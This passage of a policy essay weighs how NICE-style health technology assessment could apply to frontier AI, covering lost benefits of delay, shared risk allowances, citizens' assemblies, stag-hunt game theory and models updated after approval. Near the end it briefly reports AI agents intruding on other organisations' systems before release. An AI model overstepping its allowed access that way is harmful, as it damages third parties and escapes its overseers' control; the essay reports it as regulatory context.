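The natural substitute is the benefit that people lose when a regulator refuses or delays a model. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it for a year to make it safer would then lead to 100,000 more deaths. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people and has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, the delay would save at most 1,000 lives on average. It would therefore lose far more lives than it saved across the experts'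 whole range. But if the danger is extinction, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000 (100,000 ÷ 8 billion).

Counting lost benefits can therefore settle some cases that the limit of 10 could not, and ignoring them would be unfair to people who are ill now. But they are much harder to measure than the care that the NHS displaces, which Claxton's team could estimate from records of past spending and deaths. The benefits of a cure that does not exist yet can only be forecast, and the forecast usually comes from the company that wants to sell the model. The loss also depends on competitors. If a rival's model would find the same cure three months later, delaying this one would lead to 25,000 deaths rather than 100,000.

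Lost benefits also cannot replace the basis for NICE's threshold, which is what the NHS spends to produce one QALY, as estimated by Claxton. They show what people would gain by accepting a risk, but people still have to decide whether the gain is worth it. That judgment is more like answering a survey about how much they would pay for a QALY.

A government could create the missing budget by limiting the total risk from all AI models and making companies share the allowance. Suppose the allowance is a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe a year. One model would use 80% of it and bring benefits of £10 billion, while two others would each use 40% and bring £6 billion. The allowance is enough for either the first model or the other two, so the regulator should approve the other two, which together bring £12 billion for the same risk. This is how NICE compares uses of money, and it would stop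 risks from accumulating unnoticed. But the legislature would still have to choose the size of the allowance, and the regulator would have to distinguish a model that uses 40% of it from one that uses 80%, when experts can barely distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100 million.

### People without a vote

When EU member states disagree about a medicine, each can decide for itself, and a drug that Germany rejects need not affect German patients. With frontier AI, the most permissive government would in effect set the limit on risk for everyone, because a virus engineered with a model's help could spread to countries that had banned that model.

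That government would also have a reason to set the limit too high. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If a catastrophe killed people everywhere at the same rate, a limit of 10 expected American deaths would allow 250 worldwide, while most of the profits would go to American companies. The experts in MIT's survey noticed a similar imbalance within countries, where the public and the users of AI are the most vulnerable but developers and governments are the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

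Future people cannot vote, and discounting reduces the weight given to their lives. At the 3.5% annual rate that NICE has normally used, a life saved in 100 years counts about a thirtieth as much as one saved today. Shulman and Thornley's calculation is a partial answer, since precautions that protect people now also protect their descendants. They argue that people who care about the distant future should ask governments for no more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify, partly because voters would not accept much greater sacrifices. That seems a sensible political strategy, but it does not cover harms that fall mainly on later generations.

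*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to give the people at risk a voice. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Their essay appeared days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the industry needed to control its pace. Landemore and Tang think these leaders cannot simply agree to slow down, because American companies and officials fear that China would then win, and China fears something similar about the United States.

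Many people see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Landemore and Tang compare it instead to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after one only if he thinks someone else will leave first.

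Invented scores for one of two rival countries make the difference clear:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 6 | 4 |

The country does best if both slow down, and it should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections that raise its confidence can therefore change its decision. But if racing ahead alone is worth 12 instead of 6, the country should race whatever its rival does, and inspections will not help. The argument depends on whether a lead in AI is worth more than a shared slowdown.

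Landemore and Tang think the lead is worth less, because a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. President Trump evidently values the lead more highly. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it is mistaken about the danger. Changing its mind would take better evidence of the risk, which the experts lack.

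Trust is also harder with more companies. If ten companies must all hold back, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that any one company's nine rivals all hold back is 39%. On the scores above, that company should then race, even though each rival will probably hold back.

Landemore and Tang's answer is assurance, which they say requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Landemore and Tang object that these evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own risk thresholds. This gap is real, but it is less clear that a citizens' assembly could fill it.

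A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described how a global process might work. AI chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the results online, and local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally under the United Nations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for choosing members by lot. The result of the process would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies.

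Of the bodies discussed here, only a global assembly would give most of the people at risk any representation. It could also state publicly what level of catastrophe risk it found acceptable, and governments that allowed more would have to explain why. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* gives such assemblies a similar role, in which they set limits in advance for officials who must act quickly in an emergency and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

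The evidence from a global citizens' assembly would be weak, though. In an assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese. The US government might not trust the result, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to contradict their governments. Members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would depend on the same evaluators as everyone else. They would also depend on whoever briefed them, and the choice of briefers matters more when experts disagree so widely.

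An assembly chosen by lot also disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too much on such temporary groups and should pay more attention to lasting publics, which can keep up pressure on those in power. An assembly could recommend a risk limit with some moral authority, but enforcing it would still require a treaty between governments that currently want to win the AI race.

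### Models that change after approval

Unlike a medicine's chemical formula, software changes after NICE appraises it, and HTA bodies are already struggling with this in medical AI. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), a NICE-funded report on the problem, uses "frontier AI" to mean health-care AI systems whose effects depend on how a hospital sets them up and that keep changing after installation. Its example is an assistant that writes clinical notes and searches patient records. The assistant's effects depend on which data it can access and whether a doctor must approve its work, and its maker can change it remotely without renaming it.

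Even excellent evidence about such a product can go out of date. Hill and colleagues therefore recommend that NICE approve a particular version, set-up and use, and state in advance which changes would trigger a review. Companies would also submit plans for testing and announcing updates. But the researchers consider version-specific guidance only moderately feasible and the update plans a longer-term goal. The NHS can also refuse to buy these products, which gives it more leverage than a regulator has over a model that people can use anywhere.

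The same approach would help with general-purpose models, if the regulator chose its triggers carefully. Suppose a company must seek a new review whenever an update increases the estimated risk by at least 10%. Eight updates of 9% each would roughly double the risk without triggering a review (1.09<sup>8</sup> = 1.99). The regulator should therefore measure each update against the last version it fully assessed, not against the previous update. Speed would still be a problem. If an assessment takes six months and a new version comes out every two, the assessors will always be about three versions behind. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI now does more of the work. A regulator could avoid falling behind by banning the release of any version it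 had not assessed, but every delay would deprive users of some of the benefits.

HTA also begins too late for AI. NICE appraises a drug when a company wants to sell it, and a drug that is still in the laboratory can hardly hurt the public. AI models can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Hendrix reports that agents run by Anthropic and Meta have also intruded on other organisations' systems. An AI regulator would therefore need to approve the conditions under which companies train and test their most capable models. This would be closer to how governments license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses than to how NICE appraises drugs.

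Drug companies also know more about their products than NICE does, but the law requires them to run trials, and regulators can check the results. Nothing about AI prevents governments from using ordinary regulatory powers to narrow the same gap. They could choose the evaluators themselves, guarantee those evaluators access, and block any model whose developer withholds evidence.

Access to a developer's records would not help a regulator with what the developer does not know. Kornbluh notes that before selling its shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A drug company that is unsure about a side effect can run a larger trial, but a regulator with full access to Anthropic's records might find only that the company was as uncertain as everyone else. The regulator would then have to decide whether a company may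 release a model whose behaviour it cannot verify.
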